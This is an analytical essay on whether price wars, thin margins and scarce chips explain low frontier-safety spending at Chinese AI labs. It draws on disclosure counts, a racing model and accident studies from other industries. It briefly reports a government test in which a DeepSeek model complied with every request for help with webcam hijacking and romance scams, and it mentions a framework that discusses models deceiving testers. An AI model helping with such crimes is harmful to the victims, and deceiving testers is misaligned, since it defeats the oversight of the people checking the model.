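# Price wars, thin margins and scarce compute as explanations for low safety spending at Chinese AI labs

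## The labs, the safety work and the gap to be explained

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and let anyone download many of them. But they publish little about severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or whether its makers could lose control of it. One common explanation is economic. Chinese developers have fought a price war since 2024, their models earn little more than they cost to run, and American export controls keep the best chips scarce. The argument is that this leaves nothing for safety teams. That explanation is plausible but hard to check, partly because outsiders mostly see what the companies publish, not what they spend.

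### The nine developers

Nine companies lead the field in China. Four are giants whose other businesses pay for their AI work. Alibaba runs online shopping sites and rents out cloud computing, and its Qwen models have users worldwide. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes most of its money from games, advertising and payments. ByteDance sells advertising on the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao. Baidu grew rich on search advertising. It long kept its models closed but has since released some of its flagship models for download, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*.

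The other five are start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, differs from the rest because it grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to Lynskey's *LLM History Series*, High-Flyer's trading revenue paid for DeepSeek's research, which spared it the usual rounds of fundraising. That may be changing, since the business newspaper Yicai reported in November 2026 on 31 backers of a new DeepSeek funding round. Moonshot makes the Kimi chatbot and sells subscriptions and access to its models, and venture capital covers the shortfall. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and built its business on installing models for Chinese companies and public bodies. MiniMax became known for consumer apps, many of whose users live outside China. StepFun, in Shanghai, works on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and its investors include Tencent and state funds.

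These companies sell access to their models in much the same way. A customer's software sends text to the model through a paid connection called an API, and the developer charges by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. Running a finished model to produce an answer is called inference. Inference and training both use the same compute, the processing capacity of the AI chips a company owns or rents. If a lab takes in 100 yuan for API use and spends 80 yuan on the chips and electricity behind it, its gross margin is 20 per cent, and it still has to pay its researchers and fund its next training run from the remaining 20 yuan.

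Many of the nine also release open weights, meaning they publish a model's parameters (the numbers produced by training) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A rival cloud company can then sell access to the same model without paying the developer, unless the licence restricts this.

### Two kinds of safety work

In China, "AI safety" refers to two largely unrelated activities, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

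Frontier-safety work is research, testing and safeguards aimed at preventing severe harm from the most capable models. These harms are cyberattacks, chemical or biological misuse, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer steer, correct or shut down a model. The basic tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can give substantial help with one of these harms. In a biology evaluation, for instance, testers might check whether the model can help a novice past the steps where untrained people usually fail. A developer that takes such tests seriously normally publishes a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

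DeepSeek published a document of this type on 3 December 2026. It names those same four risk areas and sorts unreleased models into three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model goes in the lowest tier for a given risk area if it is weaker there than the best open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety checks. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and a committee's approval before DeepSeek releases its weights. For models in the top tier, which are level with the best closed ones, DeepSeek requires evidence of a comfortable margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

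Content safety is the work of keeping a model's output within rules on illegal, politically sensitive or offensive material. Chinese firms do spend on this, because the state makes it a condition of offering a chatbot to the public. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a developer must give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages covering the sources of the training data and the security measures. The developer must also submit a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms across 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity and violence. The model also has to answer sensitive questions acceptably, and developers test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to a Wall Street Journal account that ChinaTalk cites. The regulator has received more than 6,000 filings. Alibaba has 67 products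 and algorithms on the register, and DeepSeek has three.

American government tests show that a Chinese model can be politically reliable and still help users commit crimes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, asked a DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds that end in a fake investment. The model complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models also found that their answers kept close to the Communist Party's positions.

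CAISI and the Just Security article warrant some caution, because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI and the article argues for restricting Chinese models. A webcam hijack is also much less serious than a catastrophe. But an open-weight model has few defences against misuse other than its training to refuse, because whoever downloads it runs it without the filters on the developer's own service.

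A lab cannot lawfully launch a chatbot in China without a content-safety filing, but no Chinese rule yet obliges developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous capabilities. A lab can therefore skip a biology evaluation and still launch on schedule. In September 2026, a government standards committee issued an AI safety framework that discusses models deceiving their testers and escaping from closed test environments. It sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models.

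### What SemiAnalysis counted

The best available measure of the gap comes from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, which in October 2026 published a review of everything it could find on Chinese releases. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the totals. The review covered 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6 per cent). Only nine (1.1 per cent) had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

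The review used a generous definition of a result. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of the review, reports that it counted any concrete published findings on harmful answers, attempts to get round a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, provided that they concerned an identifiable version. A table of refusal rates on offensive questions, which is content safety or close to it, would therefore qualify, but a general statement of principles would not.

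The record of frontier-safety work in the strict sense is therefore thinner than 3.6 per cent suggests. Four of the nine results that were ready at launch dealt with how the model behaves. Only three documents included tests of whether a model could assist a cyberattack or help with biological harm. Of these, the one released with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind.

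Antipov adds that 16 more models got their results after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. For open weights a late test is worth much less than an early one, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. (Nine and 16 make 25, so the timing of the remaining six results is unclear. Similarly, 31 and 813 leave 13 releases, which presumably came with some safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could not tie to a test of that particular model.)

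The gap is real, at least in what companies publish, although the headline percentage has two weaknesses. It counts every release equally, so a small variant of an old model weighs as much as a flagship, and a developer that issues each model in eight sizes with one safety report could look careless without being so. The period also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and well before dangerous-capability evaluations were normal practice anywhere. If these were the main reasons why so few releases have published results, results should be much more common among recent and capable models, but they are barely more common. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and are the fastest-moving part of the field, 93 per cent of releases have no published result, against 94.9 per cent for the whole sample. The totals combine the giants with the start-ups,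 however, and an explanation based on lack of money should apply quite differently to the two groups.

### Disclosure as a proxy for spending

The economic explanation is about money, staff and chips, but SemiAnalysis counted documents. As SemiAnalysis acknowledged, a lab can test a model thoroughly without telling anyone.

The evidence on whether any of the nine does so is mostly rumour. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a claim from at least one anonymous source that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability evaluations before each new model but does not mention them. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. Both the claim and the estimate are weak evidence, but DeepSeek's later conduct makes some private testing more plausible than it was.

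In November 2026 it emerged that DeepSeek had paid Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that advises on AI safety and governance, to examine one of its models. For the resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. The report came out on 26 November, ten weeks after SemiAnalysis had closed its count. If the 0813 in the model's name is a date, as it has been in DeepSeek's earlier version names, the results came out about fifteen weeks after the model. For part of that time DeepSeek had already committed the money, but an outsider looking for evidence of safety work would have found none.

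Companies can also put effort into tests whose results someone else publishes. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research body, invited companies to register their models for a round of safety assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates and public results to follow. A developer that takes part has to assign staff to it, even if the model's launch documents never mention it. No widely used standard governs how labs report dangerous-capability evaluations, so two labs that do identical work may disclose very different amounts about it.

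Counting results can also overstate a lab's safety spending. Running a public list of harmful questions through a model and reporting the refusal rate costs little, but under SemiAnalysis's definition it counts as one result, the same as a months-long biology study with specialist staff.

Chinese research papers on frontier safety are another visible sign of safety work, and their number is growing. But universities and state-backed institutes write a large part of this literature, so it reveals little about company budgets. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published a detailed safety framework with Concordia AI, and its work would raise any national count. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble other countries' AI safety institutes, classes the laboratory as a government-backed research institution, and it does not compete in the API price war.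 The growth in papers therefore shows that China has people who can do this work, which weakens lack of expertise as a rival explanation for the gap, but it does not show that the nine developers employ many of them.

A published safety budget or a count of safety staff would settle much of this. DeepSeek's December policy comes close to a staff count by setting up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Liu says the members come from management, security, legal affairs, policy, model development, product and operations. They seem to be people with other jobs who meet to approve releases, so the committee's size doesn't show how many employees work full-time on frontier safety. Liu's account of the policy mentions no budget.

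The figure that would help most is the safety share: frontier-safety spending as a fraction of a lab's whole research and development spending, or the same ratio for staff or for compute. In money terms,

frontier-safety spending = safety share × research and development spending.

A lab that spends $100 million a year on research and development and gives 0.5% of it to frontier safety spends $500,000 on safety, enough for a handful of people. A lab with ten times the budget and the same share spends $5 million. The first lab's total is small partly because the lab is small, and more revenue would raise it. But a lack of money does not by itself explain why both labs give safety 0.5%. An economic explanation of the share also has to involve opportunity cost, which is what a lab gives up when it uses money, staff or chips for one purpose instead of the best alternative. An hour of chip time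 spent on a biology evaluation cannot go to training the next model or serving a paying customer, and the fewer chips a lab has, the more that hour may be worth to it.

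## The economic explanation as an argument, and what it predicts

The economic explanation usually reaches print in pieces. One writer mentions chips and another mentions commercial survival. Assembled, the pieces make an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese developers earn thin margins on their models, because competitors keep cutting prices.
2. They therefore have little money for anything beyond training the next model and serving current users.
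3. Frontier-safety work costs enough, in money, chips or expert staff, for a lab to feel it.
4. Chips are scarce, so every hour of testing displaces training or paid use.
5. Open competition lowers the return on safeguards, since users can strip them from a downloaded model or switch to a rival's model that has none.
6. So labs cut frontier-safety work, or never start it.

The closest thing to the whole argument is in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Several people told Asia Society staff that American chip restrictions can make AI less safe by leaving Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. They had a reason to say so, since export controls and American trade blacklists were the main grievance in those conversations and safety is a convenient argument to put to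 an American visitor. The account also describes Chinese labs as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, which would hold spending down even at a lab with plenty of chips.

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that a Chinese developer's most pressing worry is breaching the content rules, because it could lose future business. A company whose political and commercial survival is already in doubt will find it hard to put first a catastrophe that may be years away. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that the economic and strategic goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety in practice. He cites the bike-sharing company Hello, which moved into self-driving cars and planned to have 70,000 of them on the road by 2027. Within about six months, one of its test cars had run over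 two pedestrians. Hello was rushing, but nothing in this example suggests that it was short of money.

Other articles address individual premises of the argument. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* covers money and chips, citing price wars, slow adoption by customers and the need to buy more domestic chips because they are weaker. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) covers the cost of safety work, reporting that sharply rising compute costs are putting financial pressure on researchers who evaluate frontier models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes that safety work is expensive, at least for the safety rules under discussion in the United States.

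Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Thin margins don't necessarily mean a small budget, since a start-up can lose money on every answer and still spend heavily on research while investors cover the loss. And a lab with a small budget spends less on everything, including training and salaries. Safety's share of the budget shrinks only if something leads managers to cut safety first. At least four things could do that, and people who cite "economics" often switch between them.

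### Four versions

In the simplest version of the economic explanation, the lab cannot afford frontier-safety work. It has no money left after paying for the chips, salaries and training runs that keep it in business. Its managers would fund the work if they had the money.

In the opportunity-cost version of the argument, a lab can have the money for safety work and still find that its chips or staff are worth more elsewhere. More money then helps only if it can buy more of whatever is scarce. Staff may be a tighter limit than chips. An engineer who can build a realistic test of whether an AI agent can break into a network could often make that agent better at coding instead. Some people Asia Society met said that export controls not only limit labs' computing power but also take up engineers' time, because labs have to adapt their models to Chinese-made chips.

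Alternatively, the work may earn no revenue. A customer comparing two APIs can see the price and the coding scores, but will rarely pay extra for evidence that a model would not help a bioterrorist, and most victims of an attack would not have been customers. Content safety is different, because a company needs it to launch a chatbot. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gives another reason why a lab might see no return. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend). If so, paying for the work themselves would seem wasteful to them however much money they had. But although a lab in Hangzhou can copy a training method published in California, it can't rely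 on anyone there to test its unreleased model.

Finally, a lab may fear that rivals would overtake it. Even if it has the money and chips for safety tests and sincerely wants to run them, a competitor that skips them releases its product first. A mathematical model formalizes this version of the explanation.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build AI could end badly even when every team wants to avoid disaster. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

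Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to that team, since that is the difference between winning and letting a rival win. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

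s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. With four teams s falls to 0.5, and with nine it falls to 0.22, which makes the chance of disaster 78%. Halving the enmity among the nine teams lowers that chance to 56%. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on precautions.

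Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are public, the leading team knows how far ahead it is and sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. With two teams and the same values as before, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. Chinese developers are probably close to the fully informed case, because benchmark scores and open weights let each of them see within days how good a rival's model is.

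On 13 September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, published a blog post about being caught in such a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model quickly, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. He argues that slacking off, or even sabotaging DeepSeek's training, would achieve nothing because other companies' models would end his career in the same way. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he writes. He also expresses a lot of enmity, comparing Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

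Liu Shengyu's post shows the racing motive in someone who builds these models, but it is weak evidence about safety budgets because he was writing about his trade and the future of society, not about evaluations. According to Zhang, DeepSeek neither publicly supported the post nor asked Liu to take it down.

The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include money, so money can matter only by changing capability, mostly by changing who is ahead. If capabilities are public and every team receives the same boost, the gaps between teams stay the same and so does the leader's safety. But when each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that weak teams take the biggest risks, so a chip shortage could lower safety by making a lab weak.

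The model fits the Chinese market only loosely. It assumes a single finishing line and one winner, but Chinese labs release models every few months, and a lab in third place still has customers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another of the experts in Thompson, thinks the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by pressing on, though both would be better off if both held back. But Sheehan doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and the model applies only if the prize is roughly that large. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a lab down. Delaying a launch for a month of biology tests does, but publishing the results of tests that staff have already run takes almost no time.

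### Why poverty alone does not lower the safety share

If every lab spends the same share a of its budget B on frontier safety, a poorer lab can do much less testing, but it isn't favouring other work over safety any more than a richer lab is.

To get a lower share at the poor lab, the argument needs some spending that comes first. Say a lab must spend a minimum M on capability work to have a model that anyone will use, and gives safety a fraction a of whatever remains:

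safety spending = a × (B − M)

safety share = a × (1 − M/B)

With a = 5% and M = 80, a lab with a budget of 100 has 20 left after the minimum and spends 1 on safety, which is 1% of its budget. A lab with a budget of 1,000 has 920 left and spends 46 on safety, or 4.6%. The two labs have the same preferences, but the richer lab's share is more than four times as large. A lab with a budget of 80 or less spends nothing on safety.

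Most of the rise happens at small budgets. The share is already 3% at a budget of 200, and it is 4% at 400. This kind of money shortage can therefore explain why a struggling start-up has a lower share than a company with several times the minimum, but not much of a difference between two companies that are both far above it.

But the minimum rises when rivals train larger models, because a lab then has to spend more to keep its customers. A lab with a budget of 1,000 and a minimum of 900 spends 5 on safety, or 0.5%, a smaller share than the poor lab in the first example. A rich company in an expensive race can thus behave like a poor one, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was short of money or afraid of being overtaken. The formula also applies to chips. A lab with plenty of cash but barely enough chips to train a competitive model would devote a small share of its compute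 to safety.

Fixed costs have the opposite effect. A basic set of dangerous-capability evaluations costs roughly the same at a small lab as at a large one. If it costs 2, it takes 2% of a budget of 100 and 0.2% of a budget of 1,000. Among labs that run only the basic tests, the poorest would spend the largest share of its budget on safety. A low share at a large lab might therefore reflect its size rather than neglect.

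The argument so far treats a as fixed, while the other versions of the explanation concern what determines a. If safety earns nothing and managers don't otherwise care about it, a is close to zero, and a × (B − M) stays close to zero however much money the lab raises.

### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

Economists have studied whether companies cut back on safety when money is short, mostly in industries where they can count accidents. The results suggest that a shortage of money has a modest effect, which is stronger in smaller firms. One study finds that opportunity cost has a larger effect.

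*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue). It controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes over time that affected all airlines. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it hard to explain the result by saying that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

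The effect was clearest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect of margins on accidents at the largest. The accident data were too sparse to confirm that the size groups differed. There is much stronger evidence of a difference in data from 1981 to 1986 on incidents, which are hazards that did not end in serious injury or damage. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, whereas large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, since airlines have some discretion over what they report.

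Earlier airline studies had found little correlation between finances and accidents. Rose attributes this to their small samples, which is plausible because the correlation also became statistically inconclusive when Rose split the larger sample into shorter periods. A later study is harder to reconcile with the idea that poorer companies are simply less safe. BYU, an American university, reported that Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial performance was either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The risk was highest when an airline was near its profit target, where a small saving might determine whether it hit the target. An AI lab days from a promised launch date could be similarly tempted to cut safety work, whatever its finances.

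The best evidence on workplace injuries comes from Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), who matched American injury records for 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) relative to its assets, injuries the next year rose by 5.6% of the average rate. Injury rates were also lower at companies with more cash, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. So they studied events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries broadly fell after windfalls and rose after losses, especially at companies with a lot of debt.

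Cohn and Wardlaw also cite contrary evidence from Filer and Golbe (2003), who found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. They reply that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. The one Chinese study they mention, by Nie and Zhao, found more coal mining deaths at firms with more debt.

None of these studies distinguishes a company that cannot afford safety from one that has something more profitable to do. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) do so for American metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety equipment, but each hour of safety training costs it more in lost output. The first effect should make the mine safer and the second should make it more dangerous. A mine has almost no influence over the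 world price, so price changes work as a natural experiment. Using quarterly prices for 16 metals over three decades, they found that a 1% price rise led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13% more safety violations.

They then looked at mines whose owner also ran mines producing other metals. If the price of copper rises, for example, a company's gold mine can receive some of the extra cash, but an hour of lost gold production costs no more than before. Injuries fell at mines in this position. So a shortage of money does reduce safety, as premise 2 requires, but when the price of a mine's own metal changed, the opportunity cost of lost production mattered more.

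The mines suggest two different forecasts for AI. A boom in demand for a lab's own models could reduce its frontier-safety work, because each chip would earn more from customers. Profits from another business, such as Alibaba's shopping sites or Tencent's games, are like cash from a sister mine and should increase that work. The second forecast depends on money being able to buy what the lab lacks. If export controls keep chips from these large companies too, their cash will relieve only part of the shortage.

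The effects could be larger or smaller in AI than in these industries. Cohn and Wardlaw think that companies cut safety early because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, and because serious accidents are rare. These reasons apply more strongly to a lab trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Airlines and mines also have strong reasons to be safe even in bad years, because they face government inspectors and because accidents can drive away passengers and raise wages and insurance premiums. A Chinese AI lab faces much weaker pressure on severe risks, so it can cut safety work more freely when money is short, but it also has less reason to restore that work when money returns.

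The studies by Rose, by Cohn and Wardlaw, and by Charles and colleagues mostly measured changes of a few per cent, or around a tenth, at companies that already had inspections, training and maintenance. Chinese AI labs, by contrast, have published very little safety work, as the SemiAnalysis count showed. Evidence that firms with less money trim existing safety programmes is weak support for the claim that a lack of money stopped labs from starting them. The accident studies are also hard to compare with the count of Chinese releases, because they measured harm and the count measures documents.

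### Where the versions disagree

All four versions predict little safety work at a poor start-up with few chips and many rivals, so evidence from such a lab can't distinguish between them. Rich Chinese firms provide a better test, as does safety work that costs almost nothing, such as publishing results already in hand or writing down the conditions under which a lab would hold back a model. A lab that has just raised money provides a third test, unless its rivals have raised as much at the same time.

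No single version of the economic explanation fits recent events neatly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column of 1 December, lists safety steps that five Chinese developers took in the preceding weeks. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Hy4, and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in one. If money were the obstacle, we would expect a giant to do this first. But start-ups also acted. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lab that feared only being overtaken would not give up some capability in a crowded market, as Moonshot did. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, including official plans for a law covering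 the whole life cycle of AI, rather than to any improvement in the companies' finances. If that is right, a rose while B stayed much the same.

Some AI companies outside China also do weak safety work. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Chinese prices and export controls can't fully explain xAI's failing grade.

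The table gives the prediction of each version when the other three are set aside.

| Version | Rich Chinese firms | Safety work that costs almost nothing | A lab that has just raised money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab cannot pay | A clearly higher safety share than at poor start-ups | Even poor labs do it | Safety spending and the safety share both rise soon afterwards |
| Chips or staff are worth more elsewhere | A low share wherever chips or experts are scarce, however much cash the firm has | Labs do it if it needs few chips and little expert time | Little change unless the money buys chips or staff; a fall is possible if demand for its models is booming |
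| Safety earns no revenue | As low a share as at start-ups, unless customers or regulators reward the work | Labs often skip it, especially if the results could embarrass them | No change, unless the new investors ask for it |
| Rivals would overtake the lab | A low share while rivals are close, and a higher one at a firm with a clear lead | Labs do it if it delays no launch and weakens no model | The money goes into training; safety improves only if the lab pulls well ahead |

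## The price war that began in 2024 and its effect on margins

The economic explanation for low safety spending depends on price cuts having left Chinese developers with thin margins, and low prices are poor evidence of that. Prices fell by more than 90% on some models in May 2024 alone, but the cost of running a model also fell, and much further at some companies than at others.

### Sixteen days in May 2024

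On 6 May 2024, DeepSeek began selling its new model, DeepSeek-V2, at 1 yuan per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model writes back). Baidu was charging 120 yuan for its top model, Ernie 4.0, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Rivals responded within days. The prices in the table come from KrASIA and two other news reports, Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024) and Zheng's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024).

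| May 2024 | Company and model | Change (yuan per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V2 | New model at 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 11 May | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | From 5 to 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | Priced at 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | From 20 to 0.5 |
| 21 May | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent, Hunyuan-Lite and Hunyuan-Pro | Lite free, Pro 70% cheaper |
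| 22 May | iFlytek, Spark Lite and Spark3.5 Max | Lite free, Max at 21 |

ByteDance quoted a price of 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, which it said was 99% below the industry average for business customers. Baidu made its two models free four hours after Alibaba's announcement. Zhang Junlin, a head of research at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Yicai that the models had become so alike that when one internet company cut prices, the others had to follow. Lim notes that Alibaba and Tencent were already fighting a price war in cloud computing, and that Chinese carmakers were fighting another.

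The best models fell in price less than the headline cuts suggest. Baidu gave away two light versions of Ernie but not Ernie 4.0, and iFlytek, a voice-software company, still charged 21 yuan for its top model. Some start-ups stayed out of the price war. Lee Kai-fu, the founder of 01.AI, kept his company's largest model at 20 yuan and said that price wars end in losses for everyone.

### Why DeepSeek's costs were lower

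*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains what made V2 cheap to run. V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its parameters are divided into many groups, called experts, and only a few are used for each token. V2 uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, about 9%, on any one token, while a dense model uses all of its parameters. According to the paper, training takes 155 billion operations per token for V2 and 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. V2 therefore needed about 40% as much computation per token, although it was more than three times as large. Answering a user takes less computation per token than training, but using only a few experts reduces it further.

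DeepSeek also saved memory. To generate each new token, a model uses a set of numbers for every earlier token in the conversation, which it stores to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation this store, called the key-value cache, grows so large that fetching numbers from memory takes longer than the calculations themselves. DeepSeek trained its models to compress each token's numbers into a shorter list and store only that. V3 uses the same compression as its predecessor, V2, and its cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore needs about 0.7 gigabytes instead of 3.3 or 5.2, which lets one server handle more users at once.

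The day after V2's launch, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated DeepSeek's margin in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, written for SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek had said that a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second at its peak. At DeepSeek's output price, this would bring in $50.40 an hour, and the server cost about $15 an hour in China, which gives a gross margin of 70%. No server is busy all the time, but on these figures DeepSeek needed to sell only about 30% of peak output to break even.

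In a July 2024 interview quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said DeepSeek's price was slightly above cost. He denied that the company had lowered it to win users, and said it had done so partly because its costs had already fallen.

### Cuts that follow costs and cuts below cost

If a company's price and its cost per token fall by the same proportion, its gross margin stays the same. If it sells below cost, it loses more money as usage grows.

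DeepSeek seems to have based its 2024 price on its costs. Baidu's free models could not cover their costs, however efficient they were. It is less clear whether Alibaba's new price covered its costs. If Qwen-Long cost less than 0.5 yuan per million tokens to run, Alibaba had been earning a gross margin of more than 97% at the old price. If it cost more, Alibaba was now selling at a loss. A margin that high is possible, since KrASIA reports that Baidu's inference costs had fallen to 1% of their original level, and other giants may have had savings they had not yet passed on. But the giants could also afford a loss. Fu Sheng, who runs the app developer Cheetah Mobile, told Yicai that they were using models to win cloud customers, and that start-ups had no such business to fall back on.

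Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues in *Virtual Fireside* (Grace and Graylin) that when products are nearly identical and customers can switch at no cost, price competition pushes margins toward zero. This standard economic result applies to companies with similar costs. A lab with much lower costs can price slightly below its rivals' costs and still keep a wide margin, while its rivals have to choose between losing money and losing customers.

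An example shows how much margins depend on costs. Suppose a company sells 1 trillion tokens a month at 10 yuan per million tokens, and each million costs it 4 yuan.

gross profit = volume × (price − unit cost) = 1 million × (10 − 4) = 6 million yuan

Its gross margin is 60%. It then cuts the price by 90%, to 1 yuan.

| Fall in unit cost | Volume | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, to 2 yuan | Unchanged | 1 million yuan | −1 million yuan |
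| 50%, to 2 yuan | Ten times as high | 10 million yuan | −10 million yuan |
| 90%, to 0.4 yuan | Unchanged | 1 million yuan | 0.6 million yuan |
| 90%, to 0.4 yuan | Ten times as high | 10 million yuan | 6 million yuan |

Suppose a lab with a 60% margin cuts its price by 90%. If its unit cost also falls by 90%, the margin stays at 60%, but sales volume must grow tenfold to restore the original profit. Without that growth, profit falls by 90%, so even a price cut fully justified by lower costs can leave a lab with less to spend. If unit cost falls by only half, the lab loses money on every unit, and tenfold growth makes the loss ten times larger. Unit cost must fall by 75% for the lab to break even.

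The effect on profit also depends on the starting margin. If the unit cost had been 1 yuan before the price cut instead of 4, the company could halve that cost, sell ten times as much and still make a profit of 5 million yuan, down from 9 million.

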